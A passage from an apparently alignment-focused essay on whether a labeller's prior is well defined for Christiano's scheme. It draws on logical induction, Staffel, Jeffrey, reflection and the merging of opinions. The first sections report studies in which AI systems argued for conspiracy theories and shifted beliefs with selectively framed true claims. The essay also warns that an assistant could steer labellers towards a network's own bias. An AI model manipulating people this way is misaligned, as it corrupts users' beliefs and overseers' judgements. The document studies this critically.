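The experiments that come closest to deliberately reversing an adviser's position are about conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their confidence that the theory was true, talked to an AI system randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and then rated their confidence again.

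| System | Change when it was told to argue for the theory | Change when it was told to argue against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +14 points | −12 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +12 points | −13 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +5 points | −11 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23 points | −17 points |

In the first of these experiments, the average starting belief was 55%. Someone who started there and moved by the average amount would end at about 69% after the supportive conversation or 43% after the critical one, a nearly threefold difference in odds. Either number would be that person's considered report after a serious discussion.

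GPT-5.2 was an exception. It usually argued against the theory it was told to support, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A person's belief after talking to an AI system can therefore depend on the system's training as well as its instructions.

Instructing the system to use only accurate claims greatly reduced its effect, partly because it then declined to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard model's, although only about 6% of the relevant claims it made while promoting theories were clearly false. Costello and colleagues think it persuaded people by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Fact-checking each statement would not prevent this kind of persuasion, because most of the statements are true.

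Talking to an AI system can change the political opinions people report. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured agreement with British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary people moved their partners by about 5 points on average, and elite competitive debaters moved theirs by 8. AI systems moved people nearly 5 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system.

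Agreement with a policy depends partly on what people want, so it isn't a probability, but the study does give evidence about how the systems persuade. In unrestricted conversations, the systems made about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them more false claims.

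*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that where training or instructions made a language model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Extra training after the main training run increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the instructions increased it by up to 27%. If a developer chose an assistant because labellers found it convincing, it could misinform those labellers.

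When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So the opinion someone reports at the end of a persuasive conversation may not qualify as their endorsed prior. But people may have forgotten good arguments as well as rejected bad ones, so the later opinion isn't necessarily better. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* describes earlier experiments with more than 2,000 people, in which conversations reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and that change persisted for two months.

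### Was it the facts, the reasoning or the selection?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why such conversations weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The system still weakened belief when they told people that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the system to inform rather than persuade, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the system to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning.

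This makes it unlikely that people were mainly responding to a friendly manner or to the belief that the system was neutral. But it doesn't separate the effect of learning new facts from the effect of thinking through consequences, because the researchers removed both at once. A participant who believes that thousands of people took part in a secret plot might change their mind after learning that investigators had examined it, or after realising how unlikely it is that thousands of people would keep a secret. The first reason is new information, while the second could come from reflection alone. If the system gives both reasons in one message, researchers can't tell which one changed the participant's mind.

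The restriction to accurate claims doesn't isolate steering either. It removes most of the false claims, but a true claim may still be new to the person who hears it. An assistant that presents ten true facts in favour of a theory and leaves out twenty against it is both supplying facts and selecting them.

The link between persuasion and the number of claims has the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that each extra claim might add a little evidence, or that more claims might make a person more likely to hear the one argument that convinces them. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Their data fit all three explanations.

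So none of these studies separates the three kinds of help. A study could do so by first asking people to write down everything they consider relevant to a question. One group's assistant would then add facts that aren't on the list. A second group's assistant would only derive consequences from the list, showing every step so that the person could reject it. A third group's assistant would repeat items from the list, choosing those that favour a high probability for half the group and a low probability for the other half. The difference between the probabilities the two halves report would measure steering. People would forget to write some things down, so an assistant's "new" fact might sometimes be only a reminder, but the researchers could ask about that afterwards.

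### Whose prior is it?

Supplying facts doesn't necessarily make a judgement unusable as a prior. If a labeller learns a fact F before judging a hypothesis h, they report P(h | F) instead of P(h). This is the prior of a better-informed person, and Bayes' rule can still combine it with the data D:

$$P(h \mid F, D) \propto P(h \mid F)\, P(D \mid h, F)$$

The difficult term is the last one, the probability of the data for someone who already knows F. F may summarise part of D, such as how fast wages grew in those years. If it does, and the scheme uses P(D | h) in place of the last term, the scheme counts the wage growth twice. The same would happen with a labeller who had lived through those years.

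This mistake is easy to make with an AI assistant, because a model trained on recent text may have learned about many of the events in D. Asking it not to mention them wouldn't be enough, since they could still affect which economic theories it presents as plausible. Schoenegger and colleagues avoided a similar problem by asking about events that had not yet happened. For past events, developers would need an assistant whose training data ended before the events in D began, and that assistant would also know less about other subjects.

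The case for calling an assisted judgement the person's own is strongest when the assistant only works out the consequences of what the person already believes. The plumber who moves from 20% to 25% can check the arithmetic and see that it uses only their own figures. They might instead decide that one of the figures was wrong, which is also a normal result of reflection. But if a person accepts a long calculation because the assistant seems reliable, their new probability depends partly on a belief about the assistant, and they may have no good grounds for that belief.

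When a tool or adviser steers a person by choosing which considerations they see, the prior they report depends partly on that choice. Debate reduces this dependence if the debaters are equally skilled and, for each important point, at least one of them has a reason to raise it. Debate doesn't prevent the omission of a consideration that neither debater knows or that both would rather avoid.

This is a problem for Christiano's scheme, which is meant to replace a network's inductive bias with human judgements. If the network helps choose what labellers think about, its bias can influence those judgements. In the husky example, an assistant biased towards the rule about white pixels could truthfully report that the rule fits every labelled photograph, that it is simple and that many image classifiers rely on backgrounds. A labeller who then rated the rule as plausible would be feeding the network's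 bias back to it as a human prior.

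## Can probability theory define the prior of someone who has not finished thinking?

In standard probability theory, an assistant that only works out what follows from a labeller's beliefs would add nothing to them, because a coherent reasoner has already drawn every conclusion. By one law of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any other statement of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

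Garrabrant and colleagues describe two ways of being unsure what a computer will output when we know its program. The input may have been chosen by a coin toss, whose result we can't work out by thinking. Or the program may calculate whether a particular digit of π is even, which we can work out by thinking. Bayes' rule describes how to learn about the coin but not about the digit.

The problem extends beyond arithmetic, because theories about the world have logical consequences too. Suppose a background text contains ten equations about an economy that together imply unemployment will reach 104%. That is impossible by definition, so the only coherent prior for the text is zero. A labeller with ten minutes to read it may find every equation sensible and assign the text a prior of 20%.

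The betting argument for coherence is just as strict. If a person gives 75% to "1,003 is prime", a bookmaker who knows that 1,003 is 17 × 59 can charge them $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and be sure of keeping the money. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every such bet.

### What a calculation is worth

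The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory of personal probability, described this difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that doing so would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

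Suppose there is a prize for naming the digit correctly, and computing it would take $30 worth of effort. A guess wins one time in ten. If the prize is $10, computing the digit raises a person's expected winnings by $9, so a sensible person guesses and gives each possible digit 10%. If the prize is $1,000, computing raises them by $900, and the same person does the work and ends up certain. The person starts with the same knowledge in both cases, so their final belief depends on the size of the prize. Deciding whether a calculation is worth the effort also takes thought, and so does deciding whether that thought is worthwhile. This regress may be the source of Savage's paradox.

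The philosopher Ian Hacking tried to weaken the theory so it could apply to real people. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), he let what counts as possible depend on what the person knows. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. Until they do, it remains possible for them that B is false. The law about implication then covers only the implications the person has noticed.

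By this standard, someone who has checked 1,003 for factors up to 13 could give a probability of either 75% or 5% that it is prime without breaking any rule. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the law in this way does not specify what probability a person should give before they find the proof.

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. He later wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through reasoning alone. In one of his examples, a chess player can already see everything on the board that is relevant to whether White can force a win, but their probability of a forced win should still change as they analyse the position.

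Good's view fits the 1,003 example well. The figures 14%, 54%, 75% and zero are one person's probabilities after four amounts of reasoning. None of them is the real one, just as a day that was cold at dawn and hot at noon has no single real temperature. If Good is right, "this person's prior for the economic theory" is also an incomplete description, because it doesn't specify the amount of reasoning. A developer who needs a single number still has to choose that amount.

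### Splitting the bill

The philosopher Julia Staffel gives a reason to treat some of those hours differently from others. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, she discusses a well-known example in which Claire and Mallory agree to split a lunch bill equally, with a 20% tip. Claire works out that they owe $25 each, and Mallory gets $27. Claire is right, but neither knows who made the mistake.

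Some philosophers think Claire should stick to $25, since she did the sum correctly. Others think she should become less confident, and a few think she should keep believing $25 while also believing that she isn't justified in doing so. Staffel points out that if Claire drops to, say, 50% for each answer, she can't sensibly stop there, because she knows that the figures on the bill support full confidence in one answer. Giving each answer 50% makes sense only while she is getting ready to redo the sum.

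Staffel calls this kind of probability a transitional attitude, one that a person holds while still deliberating. A terminal attitude concludes the deliberation, such as Claire's belief in $25, both before she compared answers and after she has checked. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel argues that probabilities can play either role, while outright beliefs are appropriate only as conclusions. She explains in *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024) that the two kinds of attitude also need different justifications. So 75% for 1,003 can be a good attitude to hold halfway through the factor checks but a bad one to finish with.

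This suggests defining a person's prior as the probability they would give once they had finished thinking. For 1,003 that gives zero. Future wages are harder, because nobody expects to finish thinking about them at 0% or 100%. If a labeller says 30%, that might be their conclusion or an intermediate estimate, and someone would have to ask them which it is.

A person can be wrong about whether they have finished thinking. In another of Staffel's cases, a detective called Sam correctly concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague then reminds him that he has hardly slept and that he often reasons badly when tired. Sam has learned nothing new about the theft, but he no longer treats the question as settled, and he won't rely on his answer until he has napped and reviewed the evidence again. The remark changed his confidence in Lucy's guilt from a terminal attitude to a transitional one.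 A labeller with a one-minute limit will often have to report a transitional attitude.

One could leave timing out by defining a person's prior as whatever their evidence supports, whether or not they ever work it out. Philosophers distinguish what a person's evidence gives them justification to believe from what they are justified in believing, which also depends on how they reasoned. On a common view that Staffel wants to preserve, Sam's evidence pointed to Lucy all along, however tired he was. For the lunch bill, defining the prior by the evidence gives $25. For an economic theory, it gives a single number only if the labeller's evidence supports exactly one probability, and subjective Bayesians deny that it does.

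### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a standard for the beliefs a reasoner holds while still thinking. They imagine the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence in a formal language, such as "1,003 is prime", and a column for each day. On day n the reasoner writes down probabilities for a finite number of sentences, and this list, P<sub>n</sub>, is the belief state for that day. The list separates what the reasoner already believes from what they could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count the ones in a much longer sum before saying whether it is even.

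A slow deductive process proves theorems in the background. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to assign good probabilities to sentences that the process has not reached yet.

Garrabrant and colleagues define "good" by treating probabilities as prices. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 75%, anyone can buy or sell shares in it that day for 75 cents, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a rule for choosing what to buy and sell based on all the prices so far. Traders must be efficient, meaning that the time needed to compute their trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

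Their orders also have to change smoothly with the price. Otherwise no price would work for a sentence meaning "my price is below 50 cents", which would be worth $1 at any price below 50 cents and nothing at 50 cents or more.

On any given day, many sentences have been neither proved nor disproved, so a trader's shares have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is logically consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such assignments, their losses never exceed some fixed amount but their gains have no upper limit.

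Suppose the reasoner assigns a probability of 75% to "1,003 is prime" every day, and a trader sells one share in that claim each day at the corresponding price. On day 20, the deductive process proves that 17 × 59 = 1,003.

| End of day | Trader's position if 1,003 is prime | Trader's position if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$2.50 | +$7.50 |
| 19 | −$4.75 | +$14.25 |
| 20 | no longer possible | +$15.00 |
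| 100 | no longer possible | +$75.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.75, and the profit grows by 75 cents a day forever. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. A bookmaker who knows some arithmetic can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

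Garrabrant and colleagues show that such markets exist by constructing, for any deductive process, a logical inductor that a computer could run. They show that there are always prices at which a given trader has no reason to trade, and they combine the efficient traders into a single "supertrader" that takes more of them into account each day.

Their convergence theorem says that for every sentence φ, the daily probabilities approach a limit:

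$$P_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi)$$

To see why, suppose the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader would never hold more than one share, so the risk would stay small while the profit grew without limit, which the criterion forbids. The full proof uses a trader whose orders change gradually with the price.

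Similar trades force the limits to be coherent. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either sentence alone. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares in each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even though nobody will ever find out which sentence is true. If those prices persisted, a trader could repeat the purchase every day, so in the limit the two prices must add up to at least $1.

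### What the market implies about 1,003

A logical inductor's probability that 1,003 is prime must approach zero, as the person's did, but before then it can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on a finite number of days doesn't stop a market from being a logical inductor. So a reasoner who says 99% on each of the first three days can meet the criterion just as well as one who says 14%, 54% and 75%.

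The criterion is stricter about endless sequences of questions. Trial division can settle whether n is prime in fewer than n steps, so an efficient trader can know the answer for n by day n. If the market kept getting such questions wrong, that trader would grow rich. By one of the theorems on timely learning, once n is large enough, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct answer for n on day n. But the theorem gives no bound on how large n must be, so 1,003 may be too small.

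Logical inductors can also predict results before the deductive process proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes ten times as long on each new input. If no general proof of this pattern exists, the deductive process has to run the program on every input separately. A logical inductor will eventually expect each output to be 0, 1 or 2 long before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

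When there is no efficient way to calculate whether claims of some kind are true, the inductor learns how often they are true. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7. This supports Savage's gambler, who said 10% because computing the digit would have taken too much work, even though that answer violates standard coherence.

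Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to apply it to. Its good properties hold only in the limit or after a delay that nobody can usefully bound. We can therefore use the theory to show that a labeller's beliefs would settle if they reasoned well forever, but not to judge whether their answer after an hour is good.

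### What unlimited thought would leave open

If a labeller could reason forever in this way, the limit of their probabilities would be an attractive candidate for their prior. It doesn't depend on a deadline, and it gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, so the text that implies 104% unemployment would get a probability of 0.

However, the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences. For these, coherence constrains only how the probabilities relate to one another. If φ implies ψ, for example, ψ must end up at least as probable as φ. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that an inductor's probability for such a sentence never settles at 0 or 1. These conditions would allow one inductor to settle at 30% and another at 60% for the same sentence. A trader who thought 60% was too high could keep selling shares in the sentence without ever profiting,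 since no proof will ever make the shares worthless.

Nearly every interesting claim in a background text is open in this sense. For example, the axioms of arithmetic don't determine what will happen to wages when machines can do most office work. A logical inductor can represent such a claim with a sentence that its axioms leave open, and learn about it by conditioning on observations. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "perform universal empirical induction given enough time to think". That is, they will learn any pattern that a computer could generate, given enough data. But two of them can disagree sharply while data are scarce. The same is true of universal priors on both counts.

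Two labellers can work out everything that follows from their beliefs and still disagree. Suppose one thinks that a theory on which automation raises wages is twice as probable as a theory on which it lowers them, and the other thinks the reverse. Both are coherent, and more reasoning gives neither a reason to change their view. Removing a person's logical ignorance therefore doesn't single out one prior for facts about the world.

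A defender of well-defined priors could accept this and reply that each labeller still has a prior, namely the limit of their own reasoning. The convergence theorem shows that a single sequence of belief states has a limit, but not that the same person would reach the same limit by a different route. Suppose a labeller could begin with the history of the steam engine or with the economics of trade, and would eventually consider everything relevant either way. On questions with a proof, both routes lead to the same answer. On open questions, an inductor's price can depend on earlier trades, and neither convergence nor coherence rules out a lasting effect of their order. We would need experiments, not just mathematics, to find out whether human reasoning about such questions has lasting effects of this kind.

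### Subtracting what a person has learned

Other philosophers look for the fixed point at the opposite end, in the person's starting prior. If U is that prior and E is the person's total evidence, then for any hypothesis h

$$P_{\text{now}}(h) = U(h \mid E)$$

This rule can handle the loss of evidence, which ordinary updating can't. The plumber who saw the boiler's pressure fall went from 20% to 60%. Suppose they later forget the reading. Ordinary updating only adds evidence, so it would leave them at 60% with no reason they could name. With a starting prior, removing the reading from E gives 20% again. In a 2016 survey, Meacham lists the loss of evidence among the problems that have led philosophers to starting priors.

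Christiano's scheme could use the same subtraction. A labeller who has lived through the events in D can't forget them on request, but U(h | E without D) would be the prior the scheme needs. We would have to know U to use this prior.

If U is what the person believed at birth, it almost certainly doesn't exist. No newborn has a probability for leaking valves, and by the time a person understands what a valve is, they have a great deal of evidence. Meacham is more hopeful about views on which a starting prior represents a person's evidential standards, or how strongly they would take various bodies of evidence to support various claims. The plumber may well have such standards today. They can say how much a fall in pressure would count in favour of a leak without ever having been in a state of total ignorance.

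This makes the starting prior partly a fact about the person, but it still has to be inferred from their answers. Suppose a labeller who remembers the events in D gives an economic theory 60%. If they took those events to favour the theory by 6 to 1, removing D returns them to 20%, but if they took the ratio to be 2 to 1, it returns them to 43%. To choose between these figures, the labeller has to judge how surprising the events would have been to someone who didn't know about them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how probable it would have seemed beforehand. An hour spent correcting for hindsight could therefore change the starting prior that an interviewer reconstructs.

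None of this matters if the aim is only to describe rational changes of belief. A philosopher can explain why forgetting should return the plumber to 20% by choosing any U that fits, without claiming that the plumber has it. But someone who wants to know what the plumber's own prior was has to defend their choice of U.

### Starting from present belief

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher at Princeton, thought a reasoner could do without an original prior. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he calls himself a Bayesian but rejects several other philosophers' definitions of the term, including one in Hacking's 1967 paper. Hacking had pointed out that Bayesians usually assume people learn by conditioning on new evidence, and that the ordinary betting argument for coherence doesn't establish this. Jeffrey argued that people often learn without acquiring any evidence they could state and be certain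 of.

Suppose the plumber only glimpses the pressure gauge in bad light. The needle looks low, and they become 70% confident that the pressure has fallen. No sentence captures exactly what they saw, so there is nothing definite to put into Bayes' rule. The plumber's earlier figures imply a 60% chance of a leaking valve if the pressure fell and a 10% chance if it didn't. Jeffrey's rule averages the two:

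$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{leak}) = 0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$$

If learning usually works like this, people have no stock of certain evidence to combine with a starting prior. Instead, they revise their present beliefs. Jeffrey called this view radical probabilism. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, explained and defended it in his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* and connected it with logical induction. A logical inductor changes its probabilities every day as it thinks, and these changes don't have to be Bayesian updates on observations.

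This is a strong reply to anyone who says that rational people must have had a prior to begin with, because it lets a rational person start from wherever they are. It helps less with elicitation. A labeller may be at 20% on Monday and 45% on Friday after four days of thought, and to a radical probabilist both can be reasonable places to start. Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine how far those four days should have moved the labeller, just as it didn't determine how confident a glimpse of the gauge should make the plumber, whose 70% was an input to the rule.

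### Expecting to change one's mind

Radical probabilists can still ask that a person's beliefs at different times fit together. The statistician Michael Goldstein studied this in his 1983 paper *The Prevision of a Prevision*, where a "prevision" is a person's best estimate of an unknown quantity. He argued that someone's present estimate should equal their present estimate of what they will estimate later. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger condition, the reflection principle:

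$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r$$

A person's present probability for A, conditional on their later giving A a probability of r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives Goldstein's condition for probabilities, which is that P<sub>now</sub>(A) equals the person's present expectation of P<sub>later</sub>(A). The condition is appealing because someone who violates it can lose money. For example, someone who values a ticket at $40 today, and is sure to value it at $60 tomorrow, will sell it today for $40 and buy it back tomorrow for $60, losing $20.

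The person thinking about 1,003 met this condition. When their probability was 14%, they could see that the checks for 2, 3 and 5 had a 4 in 15 chance of raising it to 54% and would otherwise lower it to zero. Since 4/15 of 54% is about 14%, they had no reason to expect it to rise or fall on average. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors behave similarly in the long run, when their present probabilities almost equal what they expect their later ones to be.

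This seems to make the amount of reflection irrelevant. Suppose a labeller's belief today equals their expected belief on Friday, and their belief on Friday will equal what they then expect to believe in a year. Then their belief today must also equal what they now expect to believe in a year. So if a developer asks the labeller to forecast their own considered opinion, it shouldn't matter whether the forecast is for four days ahead or twelve months.

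But the quality of that forecast depends on the thinking behind it. A labeller who says 20% and expects to say 20% on average satisfies the condition, and so does one who says 60% and expects to say 60%. The same labeller could even give both answers in one week. They might say 20% on Monday because they see a one-in-three chance of ending the week at 60% and a two-in-three chance of ending it at zero. If they reach 60% on Friday, they have obeyed the principle throughout, but a developer who collected their forecast on Monday has a different prior from one who collected it on Friday.

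The standard counterexamples show that people shouldn't always defer to their later opinions. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who is about to take it can predict that confidence, but has no reason to share it now. William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. Someone who had spaghetti for dinner tonight is certain of it, but a year from now they will have forgotten the meal. If they eat spaghetti one night in ten, they will then think there is a 10% chance that they had it on this date. They can predict this tonight, but it would be absurd for them to lower their confidence to 10% because of it.

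A defender can limit the principle to changes of mind that the person regards as rational, which deals with the drug and the forgotten dinner. Conversations with AI systems are harder cases. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, an average participant could end near 69% or near 43%, depending on which side the system argued. Under the unrestricted principle, someone who knows this and is about to talk to the system that argues in favour should move to 69% before hearing any arguments, and to 43% if they learn that the system will argue against. Most people would refuse, because the choice of side has nothing to do with whether the theory is true. But they might well defer to the opinion they would hold after a fair hearing of both sides. So a person has to decide which kinds of reflection they trust before they can use their expected future belief to settle their present one.

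## When does the amount of reflection change what the machine learns?

Someone who would trust the opinion they reached after considering a question fairly still has to say how long they should consider it. Bayesians have long hoped that people with very different priors would reach the same posterior once they had seen enough data. If they do, it hardly matters whose prior the machine used or how long that person thought.

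David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a version of this in 1962. In the setting that QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes, two people with different priors, P and Q, watch the same endless stream of data. If P gives nonzero probability to every event that Q does, the person with prior Q should be certain that the two people's forecasts of the whole remaining stream will eventually become arbitrarily close. If the reverse also holds, both people should be certain of it. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, informally describes the condition as requiring the people to be rational and "not too opinionated".

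Davis's coin-toss prior for the priests is too opinionated in this sense, because it gives an endless run of men zero probability. Someone with that prior would never come to agree with someone who allowed for an all-male priesthood, however many photographs they both saw.

A labeller's quick prior could fail the condition if the labeller overlooked a hypothesis in a minute's thought and so gave it a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. Christiano's scheme reduces this danger because the search shows labellers texts they would never have thought of, and they only have to avoid ruling out the right one.

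Universal priors have a stronger guarantee. Any two of them differ by at most a constant factor, so using one instead of the other can increase the total log loss by only a bounded amount. This loss is usually measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

In the earlier example of the clumsy programming language, an interpreter for the ordinary language took 2,000 characters. If there are 64 characters to choose from, a random program begins with that interpreter with probability 64<sup>−2000</sup>. The clumsy prior's total log score can therefore be at most 2,000 × ln 64, or about 8,300 nats, below the ordinary prior's. Spread evenly over a billion items, this loss would be far too small to notice, but it could instead be concentrated in D*. For example, the clumsy prior could give only a 10% probability to the right answers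 to 3,600 questions in D* that the ordinary prior answered correctly with certainty.

The theorem has a similar gap. It guarantees that both people will eventually agree about the rest of a stream they keep watching, but not by any particular date. But in Christiano's scheme, the machine stops learning at the end of D and then has to answer the questions in D*, which may be of a different kind.

### An hour of thought against 220 towns

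To see what a limited amount of data can do, suppose a labeller compares two background texts about automation. The optimistic text implies that wages usually rise when machines take over part of the work, and the pessimistic text implies that they are as likely to fall as to rise. After a minute, the labeller considers the optimistic text three times as probable as the pessimistic one. After an hour, the odds have gone from 3:1 to 1:3, a ninefold change, or 2.2 nats. These figures and those in the calculations below are invented to illustrate the sizes involved.

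Let D be a list of towns where a factory automated, with a record of whether wages then rose. The chance of a rise in each town is 57% under the optimistic text and 50% under the pessimistic text, and wages in fact rose in 57% of the towns. Each town adds, on average, about 0.01 nats of evidence for the optimistic text, so about 220 towns would move a labeller's odds from 1:3 back to 3:1, cancelling the effect of the hour's thought.

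This assumes that the towns are independent, which overstates the evidence, since neighbouring towns share an economy. Over 220 towns, chance will typically add or remove about 2 nats, nearly as much as the evidence itself. After 2,200 towns the evidence comes to about 22 nats, give or take 7, and both versions of the labeller will usually favour the optimistic text by at least a million to one.

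Larger disagreements don't take much more data to resolve. After eight weeks of argument, the concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk still gave odds that differed by a factor of about 210. Closing this gap of 5.3 nats would take about 530 observations, each as informative as one of these towns. But such observations are hard to find for AI risk, as the groups' search for indicators showed.

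### Two texts that fit equally well

Suppose instead that the two texts make identical predictions about every town in D. They differ only on an event in D*, a rise in wages in the decade after machines become able to do most office work. The optimistic text gives this a probability of 0.9 and the pessimistic text 0.2. The data can't change the odds between the texts, so those odds depend only on the labeller's prior.

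If the scheme keeps only the likelier text, an hour's thought changes the machine's forecast from 0.9 to 0.2. If it averages the forecasts, weighting each text by its probability, the change is smaller:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.2) = 0.725 \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}(0.9) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.2) = 0.375$$

It is not entirely clear from Christiano's description whether the scheme picks one Z or averages over many. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay written for an AI safety training programme, observes that he says he wants a full posterior but also describes Z as the set of assumptions that works best on past data. The essay assumes that the scheme picks the single most probable text, because the concrete descriptions are hard to read any other way. In Barnes's version, Z is itself a set of probabilities for hypotheses, so the scheme would average over them.

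The difference matters most when the texts are almost equally likely. If further thought moves the odds only from 1.1:1 to 1:1.1, picking the likelier text makes the forecast drop from 0.9 to 0.2, while the average forecast falls by about 0.03. Picking one text can also hide a large change of mind. If a labeller moves from 100:1 to 2:1, the forecast stays at 0.9.

The table shows what happens if D favours the optimistic text slightly. "Minute" means prior odds of 3:1 and "hour" means 1:3.

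| Optimistic text's lead in fit to D | Likelier text, minute | Likelier text, hour | Average, minute | Average, hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| 1 nat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.824 | 0.533 |
| 2 nats | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.870 | 0.698 |
| 5 nats | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.886 |

A lead of 5 nats makes the hour's thought almost irrelevant. With a billion items in D, an average difference of only five billionths of a nat per item produces that lead. Exact ties still matter, because a very large D eliminates nearly every text that fits even slightly worse than the best, leaving mostly texts that agree about everything in D. These can disagree about anything D doesn't cover, and more data of the same kind won't separate them.

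Such ties are easy to construct. Take a good text and add that all its rules will reverse in 2030. If D ends before 2030, the altered text fits D as well as the original. A labeller will reject it whether they think for a second or a year, just as they would reject the rule that identifies huskies by snow. The amount of reflection changes the machine's answer only if the tied texts disagree about D* and more thought changes their odds enough to alter the choice or the average. The wage texts meet both conditions because both are plausible.

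### Small errors in judging fit

The calculations so far assume that people judge the fit to D perfectly. But they judge it item by item, and those judgements may also change with the time allowed.

Suppose that when labellers work quickly, they overrate one text's fit by an average of 0.001 nats per item, compared with its rival. This is the error from assigning the right answer a probability of 90.09% instead of 90%. Over 2,200 items, the error adds up to 2.2 nats, as much as the hour's thought about the wage texts. Over a billion items, it adds up to a million nats, so the odds are wrong by a factor with more than 434,000 digits. No plausible difference between priors could offset that.

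The total reaches a million nats only if the errors favour the same text on average. If they were independent, equally likely to favour either text and typically 0.001 nats in size, they would mostly cancel and leave about 32 nats, which is still far more than 2.2. A bias that affected both texts equally would cancel completely. A bias of 0.001 nats per item towards one text can change which text wins only if the true difference in fit is smaller than that, as it is for texts that tie.

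So the time people get for each item in D may matter more than the time they get to judge the whole text, although only their judgement of the whole text is called a prior. The husky example shows how a bias like this could arise. The snow rule, which is about white pixels, is easier to apply than the dog rule, which is about looking like a wolf. A hurried labeller might therefore give the correct label a probability of 95.1% under the snow rule and 95% under the dog rule. In the earlier table, the dog rule had an advantage of 6.9 nats from its prior alone. About 6,600 photographs of huskies on snow would cancel that advantage.

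### Texts that look better than they are

Errors in judging plausibility also cause harm because the search looks for texts with high scores, and a text can score high either because it is plausible or because its plausibility was overestimated.

Suppose a million candidate texts fit D equally well and are in fact equally plausible. Labellers judge the log plausibility of each text with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 2 nats. The search then picks the text whose plausibility the labellers overestimate most.

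| Candidates | Expected error of the winner | How overrated its plausibility is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | not at all |
| 100 | 5.0 nats | 150 times |
| 10,000 | 7.7 nats | 2,200 times |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 nats | 17,000 times |

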